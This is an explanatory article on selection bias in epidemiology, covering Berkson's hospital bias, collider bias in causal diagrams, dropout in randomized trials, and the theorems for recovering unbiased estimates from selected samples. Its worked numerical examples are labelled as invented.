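# Causal diagrams and selection bias: when a selected sample distorts an association

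## Berkson's hospital patients and how a causal diagram represents selection

Selection bias is the error that arises when researchers draw a conclusion about a target population from a selected sample. The target population is everyone the conclusion is about. The selected sample is the part of that population whose data the researchers analyze, such as patients who reached a hospital, people who returned a questionnaire, or workers still in their jobs on the day of a survey. If selection depends on the variables under study, an association in the sample can be stronger or weaker than in the target population, or can run in the opposite direction. Collecting more data through the same selection process makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Statisticians knew of such cases in the first half of the twentieth century. Over the past 20 to 30 years, epidemiologists have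 increasingly analyzed them with causal diagrams, which are drawings of what causes what.

The classic case comes from Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, described how medical researchers commonly sorted hospital records into a two-by-two table, one condition against another, and treated a correlation in it much as they would treat the result of an experiment. He objected that a table of hospital records looks like a table of experimental results but is produced differently. A laboratory experimenter forms the groups before applying the treatment, whereas a hospital researcher sorts people after everything, including admission, has already happened to them.

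Suppose researchers want to know whether diabetes makes cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, more likely. Either disease can bring a person into the hospital. A patient without diabetes must have come in for some other reason, such as cholecystitis. Cholecystitis will therefore be more common among the hospital's non-diabetic patients than among non-diabetic people outside it. This biases a comparison of diabetic and non-diabetic patients even if the two diseases are unrelated.

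The geneticist Sewall Wright had described this effect before Berkson, in 1921, according to *Taming Entanglement* (2025). Researchers continued to make the mistake after Berkson's paper. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* recounts a case from the late 1950s in which a famous professor named Henschen had claimed, from autopsy records, that arteriosclerosis and cancer tend not to occur together. The physician Willem van der Linden and a statistical collaborator answered with a small numerical example in which the two diseases were unrelated among the living but negatively correlated among the dead, simply because they carried different risks of death.

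### Associations, effects and paths

Two variables are associated when knowing one helps to predict the other. A causal effect, by contrast, is the change in an outcome that would follow if someone intervened to change the exposure. People who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but taking away their matches would not protect them, because smoking leads to both the matches and the cancer. Epidemiologists call this confounding, a distortion that comes from a common cause of exposure and outcome.

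The matches example comes from *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004), the paper that did the most to establish causal diagrams as a way to describe selection bias. A causal diagram, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), consists of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops, since nothing can cause itself. Hernán and colleagues require that each arrow represent a direct effect and that the diagram include every common cause of any two variables in it, even unmeasured ones. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption. For example, drawing no arrow from matches to lung cancer means assuming that matches have no direct effect on lung cancer.

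A path is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. Whether a path carries association depends on the variables in the middle of it. A chain, such as smoking → lung damage → death, carries association unless the analyst conditions on the middle variable (restricts, stratifies or adjusts the analysis by its value). A fork, such as matches ← smoking → lung cancer, behaves the same way. Matches and cancer are associated in the raw data but not among people with identical smoking histories.

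A collider is a variable on a path into which two arrows of that path point, as in diabetes → admission ← cholecystitis. A collider blocks the path, because two causes of the same event need not be related, and conditioning on it opens the path. Other variables on a path do the reverse. Hernán and colleagues explain why conditioning on a collider opens the path with an example in which a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease. Among people with heart disease, those without the gene variant are more likely to smoke, because something must have caused their disease. If these were the only two causes, everyone in the group without the variant would be a smoker. Restricting the study to people who take a diuretic prescribed for heart disease would have a similar result, because taking the drug is a consequence of heart disease and so carries information about it.

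These rules combine into a test called d-separation. A path is blocked if the analyst has conditioned on the middle variable of a chain or fork in it, or if it contains a collider and the analyst has conditioned on neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects. Otherwise the path is open. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked, and they are then statistically independent in any population that fits the diagram.

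A causal diagram represents selection by adding a variable, the selection node S, which equals 1 for units in the selected sample and 0 for the rest. Arrows run into S from whatever influences inclusion. In Berkson's example, S is hospital admission, and each disease has an arrow into it. Every analysis of hospital records conditions on S = 1, even if the regression leaves S out, because the records include only admitted patients. Since S equals 1 in every row, the analyst cannot directly estimate from those rows alone how admission depended on any other variable.

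### Two independent diseases in one hospital

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Diseases A and B each affect 10% of a population of one million, independently of each other. Everyone has a 1% chance of being admitted to hospital for unrelated reasons. Each disease carries its own 10% chance of causing admission, and all these causes act independently. A person with one disease stays out of hospital with probability 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, so the probability of admission is 0.109. A person with both stays out with probability 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.8019, so the probability of admission is 0.1981.

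| Group | People in the population | Admission probability | Expected hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10,000 | 0.1981 | 1,981 |
| A only | 90,000 | 0.109 | 9,810 |
| B only | 90,000 | 0.109 | 9,810 |
| Neither | 810,000 | 0.01 | 8,100 |

Of the hospital's 11,791 patients with A, 1,981 (17%) also have B. Of its 17,910 patients without A, 9,810 (55%) have B. In the population, 10% of each group has B. A doctor who saw only the hospital's patients would conclude that A strongly protects against B.

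Among patients with A, 17% have B, a higher rate than in the general population. Comparing them with patients without A is misleading mainly because more than half of the patients without A have B, since they have few other reasons to be admitted to the hospital.

The usual measure of association in such tables is the odds ratio, the odds of the outcome among the exposed divided by the odds among the unexposed. It equals 1 when there is no association. In the hospital it is (1,981 × 8,100) / (9,810 × 9,810), or about 0.17. Among the people who stayed out of the hospital it is exactly 1, since 9.1% of them have B whether or not they have A. In *Berkson's bias revisited*, Peritz (1984) found that this pattern is general. When the routes into the hospital are independent, as Berkson assumed, selection tends to lower the odds ratio among the people selected and leaves it unchanged among the rest.

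### The cross-product rule

The same calculation works for any selection probabilities. Let N₁₁ be the number of people in the population with both A and B, N₁₀ the number with A only, N₀₁ with B only and N₀₀ with neither, and let s₁₁, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₀₀ be their probabilities of selection. On average the sample then contains N₁₁s₁₁ people with both diseases, and so on for the other cells. The odds ratio in the sample is

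(N₁₁s₁₁ × N₀₀s₀₀) / (N₁₀s₁₀ × N₀₁s₀₁).

Gathering the N terms and the s terms separately gives

**sample odds ratio = population odds ratio × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁).**

In the hospital example, the last factor is (0.1981 × 0.01) / (0.109 × 0.109) = 0.17, which accounts for all of the spurious association.

The factor depends on the admission policy. Suppose a specialist clinic exists to treat people who have both diseases, and admits 1% of people with neither disease, 2% of those with only one and 20% of those with both. The factor is (0.20 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.02) = 5, so two unrelated diseases look strongly linked. Now suppose a hospital admits 1% of people with neither disease, 5% of those with only A, 4% of those with only B and 20% of those with both. Disease A multiplies the chance of admission by five, B multiplies it by four, and having both multiplies it by twenty, so the factor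 is 1. In this hospital, 31% of patients have B, three times the population rate, but the diseases still appear unrelated because B is equally common among patients with and without A.

All three hospitals have the same diagram, A → S ← B, with the same open path. D-separation guarantees independence only when every path is blocked, so a reader can infer from the open path only that bias is possible. The sign and size of the bias depend on how the two causes combine to produce admission, which the arrows do not show. Hernán and colleagues note that standard diagrams do not represent interactions between variables. In the third hospital, A and B are not associated among admitted patients, but selection still distorts their association among the people who were not admitted, where the odds ratio is 0.87.

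Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, put the rule in a form that covers more than fourfold tables. They write the logarithm of the selection probability as

log P(S = 1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY,

where X is the exposure and Y the outcome. The coefficient δ₃ is the interaction, the extra push toward or away from selection when X and Y occur together, over and above the product of their separate effects. The odds ratio in the sample is the population odds ratio times exp(δ₃). For two diseases exp(δ₃) is the cross-product factor again. If the outcome is a continuous measurement and the usual linear regression model holds, selection shifts the slope by δ₃ times the residual variance. With δ₃ = 0 there is no shift.

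"No interaction" here means no interaction on the multiplicative scale, which is the scale that matters for the odds ratio. The first hospital has a large negative interaction on that scale (δ₃ is about −1.8), even though each disease sends people to the ward independently of the other. This is because the two 10% chances of admission roughly add in a person with both diseases, whereas no interaction would require the two diseases' effects on admission to multiply.

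The protection also applies to the odds ratio but not to every other measure. If B affects 20% of people with A and 10% of people without A, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.25. Under the third hospital's admission probabilities, B appears in 50% of patients with A and 31% of patients without A. The odds ratio is still 2.25, but the risk ratio falls to 1.6. Gkatzionis and colleagues derive the general expression for the risk ratio, which depends on δ₂ as well as δ₃.

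### Testing Berkson against household surveys

For three decades people cited Berkson's arithmetical argument without knowing whether it mattered in practice. A 1974 review of case-control studies noted that nobody had established its practical importance. A case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't, looking for differences in past exposure, and hospitals are a convenient place to find both groups. The first test came in 1978, when Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues published *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*. They used household interviews in which random samples of the general population had reported their illnesses and any recent hospital stay, so the same survey covered both the population and its hospitalized part.

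Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, printed full counts for two of the comparisons. The hospital columns cover the 257 people who had been in a hospital in the previous six months.

| Pair of conditions | Odds ratio, general population | Odds ratio, hospitalized | People with both: population | People with both: hospitalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement | 1.06 | 4.06 | 17 | 5 |
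| Allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue | 1.89 | 0.37 | 13 | 1 |

In the first row, the two conditions are barely associated in the community but show a fourfold association in the hospital. Of the 17 people with both conditions, 29% had been in a hospital, compared with 7% to 10% in the other three groups. The cross-product of those four rates is 3.8, and multiplying it by the community odds ratio of 1.06 gives the hospital figure. If each condition had led to admission independently, the distortion would have run in the opposite direction. Having both conditions evidently made admission much more likely than Berkson's simple assumption allows. Sackett accordingly widened the definition of the bias to cover anything that makes admission rates differ, including access to care and the popularity of particular disorders and institutions.

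The second row is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on a single hospitalized person who had both conditions. One more such person would roughly double the odds ratio. An approximate 95% interval computed from the counts runs from 0.05 to 2.8, which includes the community value of 1.89. The interval for the first row is wide, about 1.3 to 12, but excludes 1. Sackett also chose these two examples from a larger set of analyses as illustrations, so we can't infer much from them about how large the bias typically is. They do show that it occurs in real admissions, and the direction of the bias in the first row can surprise someone who has only read Berkson.

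In a passage that Sackett quotes, Berkson saw no ready way to correct the hospital correlation without collecting data that would answer the original question on their own. Later theorems on recoverability made that judgment more exact by stating which quantities a researcher can compute from a selected sample and what outside data are needed.

### Champions who were not child prodigies

A recent dispute about elite performers depends on the same reasoning. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review in *Science* by Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), brought together 19 datasets on 34,839 adult top performers in sport, science, music and chess. Among these adults, the very best had on average been less outstanding when young than those just below them. Chess players ranked in the world's top three had peak Elo ratings 48 points higher than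 those of players ranked fourth to tenth, but their ratings at age 14 had been 62 points lower. The chess comparison involves groups of 15 and 9 players. The review proposes that the route to world-class performance differs from the route to early success and involves slower progress and more practice in other disciplines.

The same review reports a strong relationship in the opposite direction in the wider population. Athletes who reached international junior championships had about 49 times the odds of reaching the senior championships, compared with everybody else in their sport.

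Critics soon asked whether the review conditions on a collider. One of them, in Marginal Revolution's short blog post *How to rise to the very top?* (2025), remarked that short players do pretty well in today's NBA. Height helps in basketball, but a short man who gets into the league must be exceptional in some other way. *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes Michel Nivard's fuller version of the argument, that the negative slope among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection" and not evidence against a causal role for early performance.

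Güllich and colleagues considered and dismissed two statistical artifacts. One is restriction of range, meaning too little variation among people who are all superb. The other is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. They argue that neither fits a negative association at the top or predictors that change sign. That argument is reasonable for restriction of range, which ordinarily shrinks a correlation toward zero, but it does not rule out collider bias, which readily produces negative associations.

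The cross-product rule shows that the objection is also incomplete. Suppose the outcome is whether an adult performs at world-class or national-class level. If adult performance alone decides who enters the elite sample, people with strong and weak early records have the same chance of inclusion within each level. The four probabilities cancel, and selection leaves the association between early and adult performance unchanged. The reversal therefore requires another factor. Early success might help keep people in national squads, and hence in the data, when their adult results alone would not. Or the highest results might depend so heavily on some rare advantage that people at the top level had weaker early records than people one level down, even though a better start helps everyone.

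*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on selection in expertise research, supports the critics, using simulations and longitudinal data from chess and athletics. It finds that selection alone can produce such reversals, and that they depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researcher defines the elite. Selection could therefore fully explain the reversals, but this doesn't show that it is the actual cause. Deciding between the two readings would require data on whole cohorts of young performers, including the many who never became elite. Until such data are available, the negative slope among champions gives a coach no good reason to think that early success does harm.

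### What counts as selection bias

Epidemiologists largely agree on the arithmetic but differ over what "selection bias" means. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes an older usage, in which the term meant a failure to obtain a representative sample, and many people thought of it as mainly a limit on how far a result would generalize. Hernán and colleagues defined it more strictly as "any bias that arises from conditioning on a common effect", where one of the two causes is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. Berkson's hospital is the simplest case. The definition also covers longer causal paths, which matter because selection can create bias even when neither the exposure nor the outcome influences it directly.

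This definition separates selection bias from confounding, which older terms often blurred. Epidemiologists have used "healthy worker bias", for example, to describe both. Suppose researchers study whether an industrial chemical shortens lives, and include only people still at work when they record the outcome. The chemical has disabled some workers and forced them to leave, and poor health has driven out others. Being at work is then a common effect of the chemical and poor health, and conditioning on it creates selection bias. Now suppose the researchers instead compare the workers with the general public. Health influences both who gets a factory job and who dies, so it is a common cause, and Hernán and colleagues would call the result confounding. Researchers need to correct for selection in the first case and adjust for the common cause in the second.

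Selection can mislead even without a collider. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in severe cases of a disease and by 2 points in mild ones. In the target population, 20% of cases are severe, so giving everyone the drug would lower the risk by an average of 3.6 points. In the hospital, 70% are severe, and a flawless randomized trial among its patients would find a reduction of 7.6 points. This is a real causal effect for those patients, but it is more than twice the effect in the population. No collider is at work between drug and death, because the patients were randomized after they were admitted.

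Haidong Lu and co-workers proposed in 2022 that this too should count. They define selection bias as any departure, caused by selecting the sample, from the true effect in the population before selection, and they divide it into two types. In *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, Mathur and Shpitser (2024) express the total bias as the sum of the two. Type 1 bias is the gap between the estimate and the true effect in the selected sample, which conditioning on a collider can produce. Type 2 bias is the gap between the true effect in the selected sample and the true effect in the target population. The drug trial has no type 1 bias and 4 points of type 2. If the exposure has no effect on anybody, type 2 bias cannot occur, but conditioning on a collider can still produce type 1 bias and make the exposure look harmful or protective.

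Whether to call the second kind a bias depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the population it refers to. The trial's 7.6 points are correct for a hospital physician but not for a health minister. Even so, the broader usage has become more common. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (2026) lists both types under selection bias, and Hernán titled a 2017 commentary "Selection bias without colliders". *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* gives another definition, which starts from the outcomes each person would have under each exposure and also allows for cases with no collider. Selection can also create correlations where there is no causation, as Price (2026) argues in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* as a step toward a claim about quantum physics. For example, if we keep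 only the positions at which the binary digits of π and e are not both 1, a 1 in either number guarantees a 0 in the other.

Type 2 bias is awkward to draw because it requires a variable that both changes the size of the effect and influences selection, as severity does in the drug trial, and an ordinary causal diagram has no symbol for one variable changing another's effect. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* uses a dotted arrow that points at another arrow, and describes this notation as informal. Mathur and Shpitser report that the graphical rules Lu's group offered in 2022 give wrong answers for some causal structures. Their replacement uses an extended diagram, the single-world intervention graph, which includes the values that variables would take if someone set the exposure.

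Mathur and Shpitser rework the scheme mainly because "the effect in the selected sample" becomes ambiguous when the exposure influences who gets selected. Lu, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature*, agree that earlier work had explored this situation too little. Mathur and Shpitser's example is a company that gives employees more control over their hours, hoping to reduce sick days, and studies only its current staff. The program may also persuade people to stay who would otherwise have left, including some with chronic illnesses, so who is in the sample depends on the program. "The effect" could then mean the effect on the people employed now. It could also mean what Mathur and Shpitser call the net treatment difference, which is the average number of sick days among those who would be on the staff if everyone had the program,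 minus the average among those who would be on the staff if nobody had it.

The two can have opposite signs. Suppose that without the program, 80 healthy employees take 4 sick days a year each, and 20 chronically ill employees, who would have taken 16 each, resign. With the program, the 20 stay, and everyone takes one day fewer than they otherwise would. The staff average rises from 4 days to 5.4, although the program has reduced sick days for every person. If the company assigned the program at random and later compared current employees who had it with those who did not, the employees who had it would be expected to average 1.4 more sick days.

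## Dropout from a randomized trial and the rules for recovering the right answer

Random assignment would not have protected the company's comparison, because the program influenced who stayed on the staff. Clinical trials run the same risk whenever patients drop out, but their records often contain enough information to correct the bias. Hernán and colleagues explain the problem with a hypothetical trial of antiretroviral drugs, which suppress HIV. The researchers randomly choose which patients get the drug, then record who develops AIDS. If a patient stops coming to the clinic, the researchers never learn that patient's outcome.

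Some patients leave because they cannot tolerate the drug's side effects. Others are too ill to attend, with fever, weight loss or a low count of the immune cells that HIV destroys. These symptoms reflect damage to the immune system, which the researchers cannot measure directly and which also leads to AIDS. Let X be treatment, L symptoms, U the unmeasured immune damage, Y AIDS, and S staying in the trial. The diagram is

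X → S ← L ← U → Y.

The target population is everyone who entered the trial, and the selected sample is the patients who stayed. Analyzing only these patients conditions on S, a collider, which opens the path between treatment and AIDS.

In an invented example, each arm has 1,000 patients, half of them with symptoms at the start. The risk of AIDS is 0.6 with symptoms and 0.2 without, and the drug has no effect, so the true risk is 0.40 in both arms. Only 30% of treated patients with symptoms stay in the trial, because they have both reasons to leave. Among all other patients, 90% stay.

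| Arm | Symptoms | Patients | Probability of staying | Stayers | AIDS cases among stayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Yes | 500 | 0.3 | 150 | 90 |
| Treated | No | 500 | 0.9 | 450 | 90 |
| Untreated | Yes | 500 | 0.9 | 450 | 270 |
| Untreated | No | 500 | 0.9 | 450 | 90 |

Of the 600 treated stayers, 180 develop AIDS, a risk of 0.30, compared with 360 of the 900 untreated stayers, a risk of 0.40. A drug with no effect therefore appears to prevent a quarter of AIDS cases. Randomization gave the two arms the same share of patients with symptoms at the start, but by the end the share is 25% among treated stayers and 50% among untreated ones.

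Dropout that depends on treatment does not cause this bias by itself. Rohde and Hazlett (2023) make this point about selection after treatment in general in *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity*. If half of the treated patients left because of the drug, regardless of symptoms, the risk among those remaining would still be 0.40. If symptoms made the same share of patients leave in both arms, the risk among stayers would be too low by the same amount in both, and the comparison would correctly show no effect. The bias here arises because dropout depends on the combination of treatment and symptoms. The cross-product ratio of the four retention probabilities, (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9), is 1/3, which is the odds ratio between treatment and symptoms among the stayers.

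Equal dropout rates are therefore weak evidence against bias. Suppose untreated patients without symptoms feel well and stop coming, so only 30% of them stay, compared with 90% of untreated patients with symptoms. The treated arm is unchanged. Both arms now keep 60% of their patients, but the risk among those who stay is 0.30 in one arm and 0.50 in the other.

### Two repairs

The first repair is to calculate the risk within each symptom group and then average. Among treated patients who stayed in the trial, 90 of 150 with symptoms develop AIDS (0.6), as do 90 of 450 without symptoms (0.2). These risks are correct because, within each symptom group, the patients who left were no different from those who stayed. The researchers know from the enrollment records that half the patients in each arm had symptoms, so they weight the two risks equally: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The same calculation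 for the untreated arm also gives 0.40.

The second repair is inverse probability weighting, which counts each selected unit 1/p times, where p is its probability of having been selected. Hernán and colleagues give the example of four untreated women of similar age and immune cell count, three of whom drop out. The remaining woman gets a weight of 4 to represent all four. In the invented trial, treated patients with symptoms who stayed are each counted 1/0.3 times, and all others who stayed are counted 1/0.9 times. The treated arm then returns to 150/0.3 + 450/0.9 = 1,000 patients, with 90/0.3 + 90/0.9 = 400 cases of AIDS. The untreated arm also returns to 400 cases in 1,000.

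Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because a few patients now account for much of the result. By the usual formula for unequal weights, the 600 treated patients who stayed in the trial provide about as much information as 450 equally weighted patients would.

Both repairs require the researchers to know the symptoms of the patients who left, or at least how common symptoms were at enrollment. Knowing only how many people dropped out of each arm does not help, because counting every treated patient who stayed 1/0.6 times would restore the arm to 1,000 patients but leave the risk at 0.30.

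### What a selected sample can reveal on its own

A causal diagram can show in advance whether such a repair is possible. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, define a quantity as recoverable if it is computable from the selected sample, with any stated external data, in every model that fits the diagram. External data are measurements of some variables in the target population, free of the selection. Write P(y|x) for the probability of outcome y among members of the target population with exposure x. Their first theorem covers the case with no external data:

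**P(y|x) is recoverable from the selected sample alone if and only if X d-separates Y from S.**

If the exposure X blocks every path between the outcome and selection, then among people with the same exposure, being in the sample (S = 1) carries no information about the outcome. So P(y|x) = P(y|x, S = 1), and the researcher can read P(y|x) directly from the sample, even if the distribution of X there is badly distorted.

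The condition fails in the HIV trial because the path Y ← U → L → S stays open after conditioning on treatment. The theorem implies that two trials with different true answers can then produce the same selected data. A second invented trial, with the same risks of 0.6 and 0.2, shows how this can happen.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per arm | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share with symptoms | 50% | 25% |
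| Probability of staying, treated: with symptoms / without | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Probability of staying, untreated: with symptoms / without | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.3 |
| Treated stayers: with symptoms / without | 150 / 450 | 150 / 450 |
| Untreated stayers: with symptoms / without | 450 / 450 | 450 / 450 |
| True risk of AIDS in each arm | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Someone who has records only for the patients who stayed cannot tell which trial they came from. More patients or a better statistical method would not help, because any method gives the same answer when applied to identical data.

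The published proof begins with the smallest diagram in which recovery fails, X → Y → S, where the outcome influences selection. In the first model, the outcome occurs in half the population whatever the exposure. People with the outcome enter the sample with probability α, and people without it with a different probability β, so the outcome's frequency in the sample is α/(α + β). In the second model, the outcome has frequency α/(α + β) in the population, and selection is purely random. This model still fits the diagram, because an arrow permits an effect without requiring one. The two samples look the same, but P(y|x) is 1/2 in the first population and α/(α + β) in the second. If α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, for example, these values are 50% and 75%. Bareinboim and colleagues then construct a similar pair of models for each way in which a path can remain open between outcome and selection, including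 paths through a cause of the outcome, as in the HIV trial.

The diagram X → Y → S also describes a basic case-control study, where researchers deliberately oversample people with the disease. They can still recover the odds ratio from such a sample, but not P(y|x).

The theorem also applies to narrower questions. In the HIV trial, treatment and symptoms together separate AIDS from staying in the trial, so the risk within each combination of treatment and symptoms is recoverable from the stayers alone. Their data correctly show that the drug makes no difference to patients with symptoms or to patients without them. But the data don't include the share of each kind of patient among everyone enrolled, so the overall risk can't be recovered from them.

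### Adding data from outside the sample

The second theorem uses external data to fill that gap. Suppose a set of variables C, together with X, d-separates Y from S. The researcher has C, X and Y in the selected sample, and C and X in the target population. Then

**P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, c, S = 1) P(c|x),**

where the sum runs over the values of C. The derivation takes two lines. Any probability is an average over subgroups, so P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, c) P(c|x). Within a subgroup that shares X and C, selection is unrelated to the outcome, so adding S = 1 to the first factor changes nothing. The first factor then comes from the selected sample and the second from the external data. The first repair of the HIV trial is this formula with C = L, and the enrollment records serve as the external data. For a survey, the external data might be a census.

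The direct causes of selection always work as C, because together they separate S from everything else in the diagram. Other variables can also work, which helps when researchers cannot measure what drove people into or out of a study. If they had no record of symptoms but had a measure of immune damage, they could use U instead, because it blocks the same path at a different point. Bareinboim and colleagues show that a single d-separation test determines whether some set of the available variables will work, so researchers don't need to try every combination.

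External data on the outcome can also help. If a health agency knows how common a disease is but not how common the exposure is, the researcher may be able to recover P(x|y), the frequency of exposure among people with and without the disease. Bayes' rule then combines P(x|y) with the prevalence of the disease to give P(y|x).

### The selection-backdoor criterion

P(y|x) describes an association. To estimate a causal effect, researchers need P(y|do(x)), the probability of outcome y if the exposure were set to x for everyone in the target population. The two are equal in a randomized trial with complete follow-up. In an observational study, confounding usually makes them differ, so the researcher must deal with both confounding and selection.

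The standard tool against confounding is the back-door criterion. A back-door path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow pointing into X, such as matches ← smoking → lung cancer. A researcher looks for variables that block all such paths, compares exposed and unexposed people who are alike on those variables, and averages the results. The selection-backdoor criterion of Bareinboim and colleagues adds selection to this procedure. It takes a set of variables Z and divides it into Z⁺, the variables that X does not affect, and Z⁻, the variables that X affects directly or indirectly. The set must meet four conditions:

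1. Z⁺ blocks every back-door path from X to Y. This removes the confounding.
2. X and Z⁺ together block every path between Z⁻ and Y. The researcher may include a consequence of the exposure only if it carries no further information about the outcome.
3. X and Z together block every path between S and Y. Among people alike on X and Z, selection is then unrelated to the outcome.
4. The selected sample includes X, Y and all of Z, and the external data include all of Z.

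If Z meets them, then

**P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x, z, S = 1) P(z).**

In the HIV trial, Z is just L. There are no back-door paths because only chance determines X. The second condition holds trivially because treatment does not affect the symptoms recorded at the start. Conditioning on treatment and symptoms separates AIDS from staying in the trial, and the researchers have everyone's symptoms. The formula gives 0.40 in both arms.

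This formula weights by P(z), whereas the previous one weighted by P(c|x), so the external source doesn't need to record the exposure. If Z consists of age and sex, a census that lists them is enough, even though censuses don't record who takes a particular drug.

The third condition can rule out variables that would be enough to control confounding alone. In one of the paper's diagrams, either of two covariates blocks the only back-door path, but only one of them separates selection from the outcome. An epidemiologist could adjust for either covariate in a random sample, but needs the one that separates selection from the outcome to get the right estimate from a selected sample.

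### When the treatment changes the symptoms

The second condition often matters in trials, where researchers record symptoms at visits after treatment has begun. Hernán and colleagues consider a version of the HIV trial in which the drug affects symptoms. The diagram becomes X → L ← U → Y, with an arrow from L to S. Symptoms are now a collider as well as a cause of dropout.

Suppose half the patients in each arm have severe immune damage, and the risk of AIDS is 0.6 with it and 0.2 without it. In the untreated arm, all the patients with severe damage have symptoms, and no one else does. In the treated arm, the drug relieves symptoms in half of the patients with severe damage but does nothing to prevent AIDS. Patients with symptoms stay in the trial with probability 0.3, and the others with probability 0.9.

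| Arm | Symptoms | Patients | All AIDS cases | Stayers | AIDS cases among stayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Yes | 250 | 150 | 75 | 45 |
| Treated | No | 750 | 250 | 675 | 225 |
| Untreated | Yes | 500 | 300 | 150 | 90 |
| Untreated | No | 500 | 100 | 450 | 90 |

Among patients who stayed in the trial, the risk of AIDS is 0.36 with treatment and 0.30 without, so the drug seems harmful. This is because the drug made very sick patients comfortable enough to keep their appointments, so the researchers recorded the cases of AIDS they went on to develop.

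A researcher who overlooked the second condition might still apply the selection-backdoor formula. Symptoms are present in 37.5% of all 2,000 patients, so the formula gives 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.625 × 0.333 = 0.43 for the treated arm and 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.35 for the untreated arm. This makes the drug look more harmful than it does in the uncorrected data. The error comes from comparing patients with the same symptoms. A treated patient without symptoms may have severe immune damage that the drug is masking, whereas an untreated patient without symptoms has none.

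Inverse probability weighting still works. It gives 45/0.3 + 225/0.9 = 400 cases per 1,000 in the treated arm and 90/0.3 + 90/0.9 = 400 in the untreated arm. Weighting uses symptoms only to calculate how many of the original patients each stayer represents. It then compares the whole arms, rather than treated and untreated patients within a symptom group. Hernán and colleagues therefore recommend it over stratification when the exposure may affect the variables that influence dropout.

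Averaging also works if it uses each arm's own distribution of symptoms. That gives 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.333 = 0.40 with treatment and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 without. This applies the second theorem, and it yields a causal effect here because treatment was randomly assigned. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, extend the idea to studies with confounding. They drop the condition that fails and average the consequences of the exposure over their distribution at each exposure level. This requires external data that record the exposure together with the covariates, so a census that doesn't record drug use would no longer be enough.

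### Later extensions

The selection-backdoor criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so an effect can be recoverable even when no set of variables meets it. Bareinboim and Tian (2015), in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, found the exact condition for diagrams in which the researcher has measured every variable and has no external data. The effect is recoverable if and only if selection is not influenced, directly or indirectly, by the outcome or by any variable that causes the outcome through some route that does not pass through the exposure.

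By this test, a clinic's prescribing habits may influence who enters a study without causing bias, provided that they affect patients' health only through the drug. The HIV trial would fail the test even if the researchers could measure immune damage, because immune damage causes AIDS whatever the treatment and also produces symptoms that influence who stays in the trial.

For diagrams with unmeasured common causes, the same paper offers an algorithm that searches for a formula. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2019), in *Identification of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, proved it complete, meaning that if it fails, so must every other method. They also gave a more general algorithm for combining a selected sample with external data. Their earlier paper, *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases* (2018), deals with the common case where external data cover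 only some of the covariates. It gives complete conditions for when adjusting for covariates works and a procedure that lists all the valid sets of covariates, so that a researcher can pick one that is cheap to measure or gives a precise estimate.

### What the rules assume

All of these results assume that the diagram is correct. In the last example, a researcher who believed that the drug did not affect symptoms would have drawn the wrong diagram and reported risks of 0.43 and 0.35. Symptoms recorded after treatment began, but before anyone dropped out, could have revealed the mistake, because they were half as common in the treated arm. An unrecorded cause of dropout may not be detectable in this way. Hernán and colleagues say that the causal interpretation of a weighted estimate depends on the untestable assumption that every factor predicting both selection and the outcome has been recorded.

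Data can sometimes determine part of a diagram. Causal discovery algorithms find patterns of independence among the measured variables and summarize all the diagrams that fit those patterns in a partial ancestral graph. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes such a graph and returns a formula for the causal effect that holds for every diagram the graph represents. If at least one of those diagrams does not allow the effect to be computed, the algorithm reports failure.

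However, their target is the effect within the selected subpopulation, which is a different estimand. In the first HIV trial, it would be the net difference between patients who would stay in the trial with the drug, whose risk is 0.30, and those who would stay without it, whose risk is 0.40. The algorithm can be correct about these patients without showing a doctor that the drug is useless.

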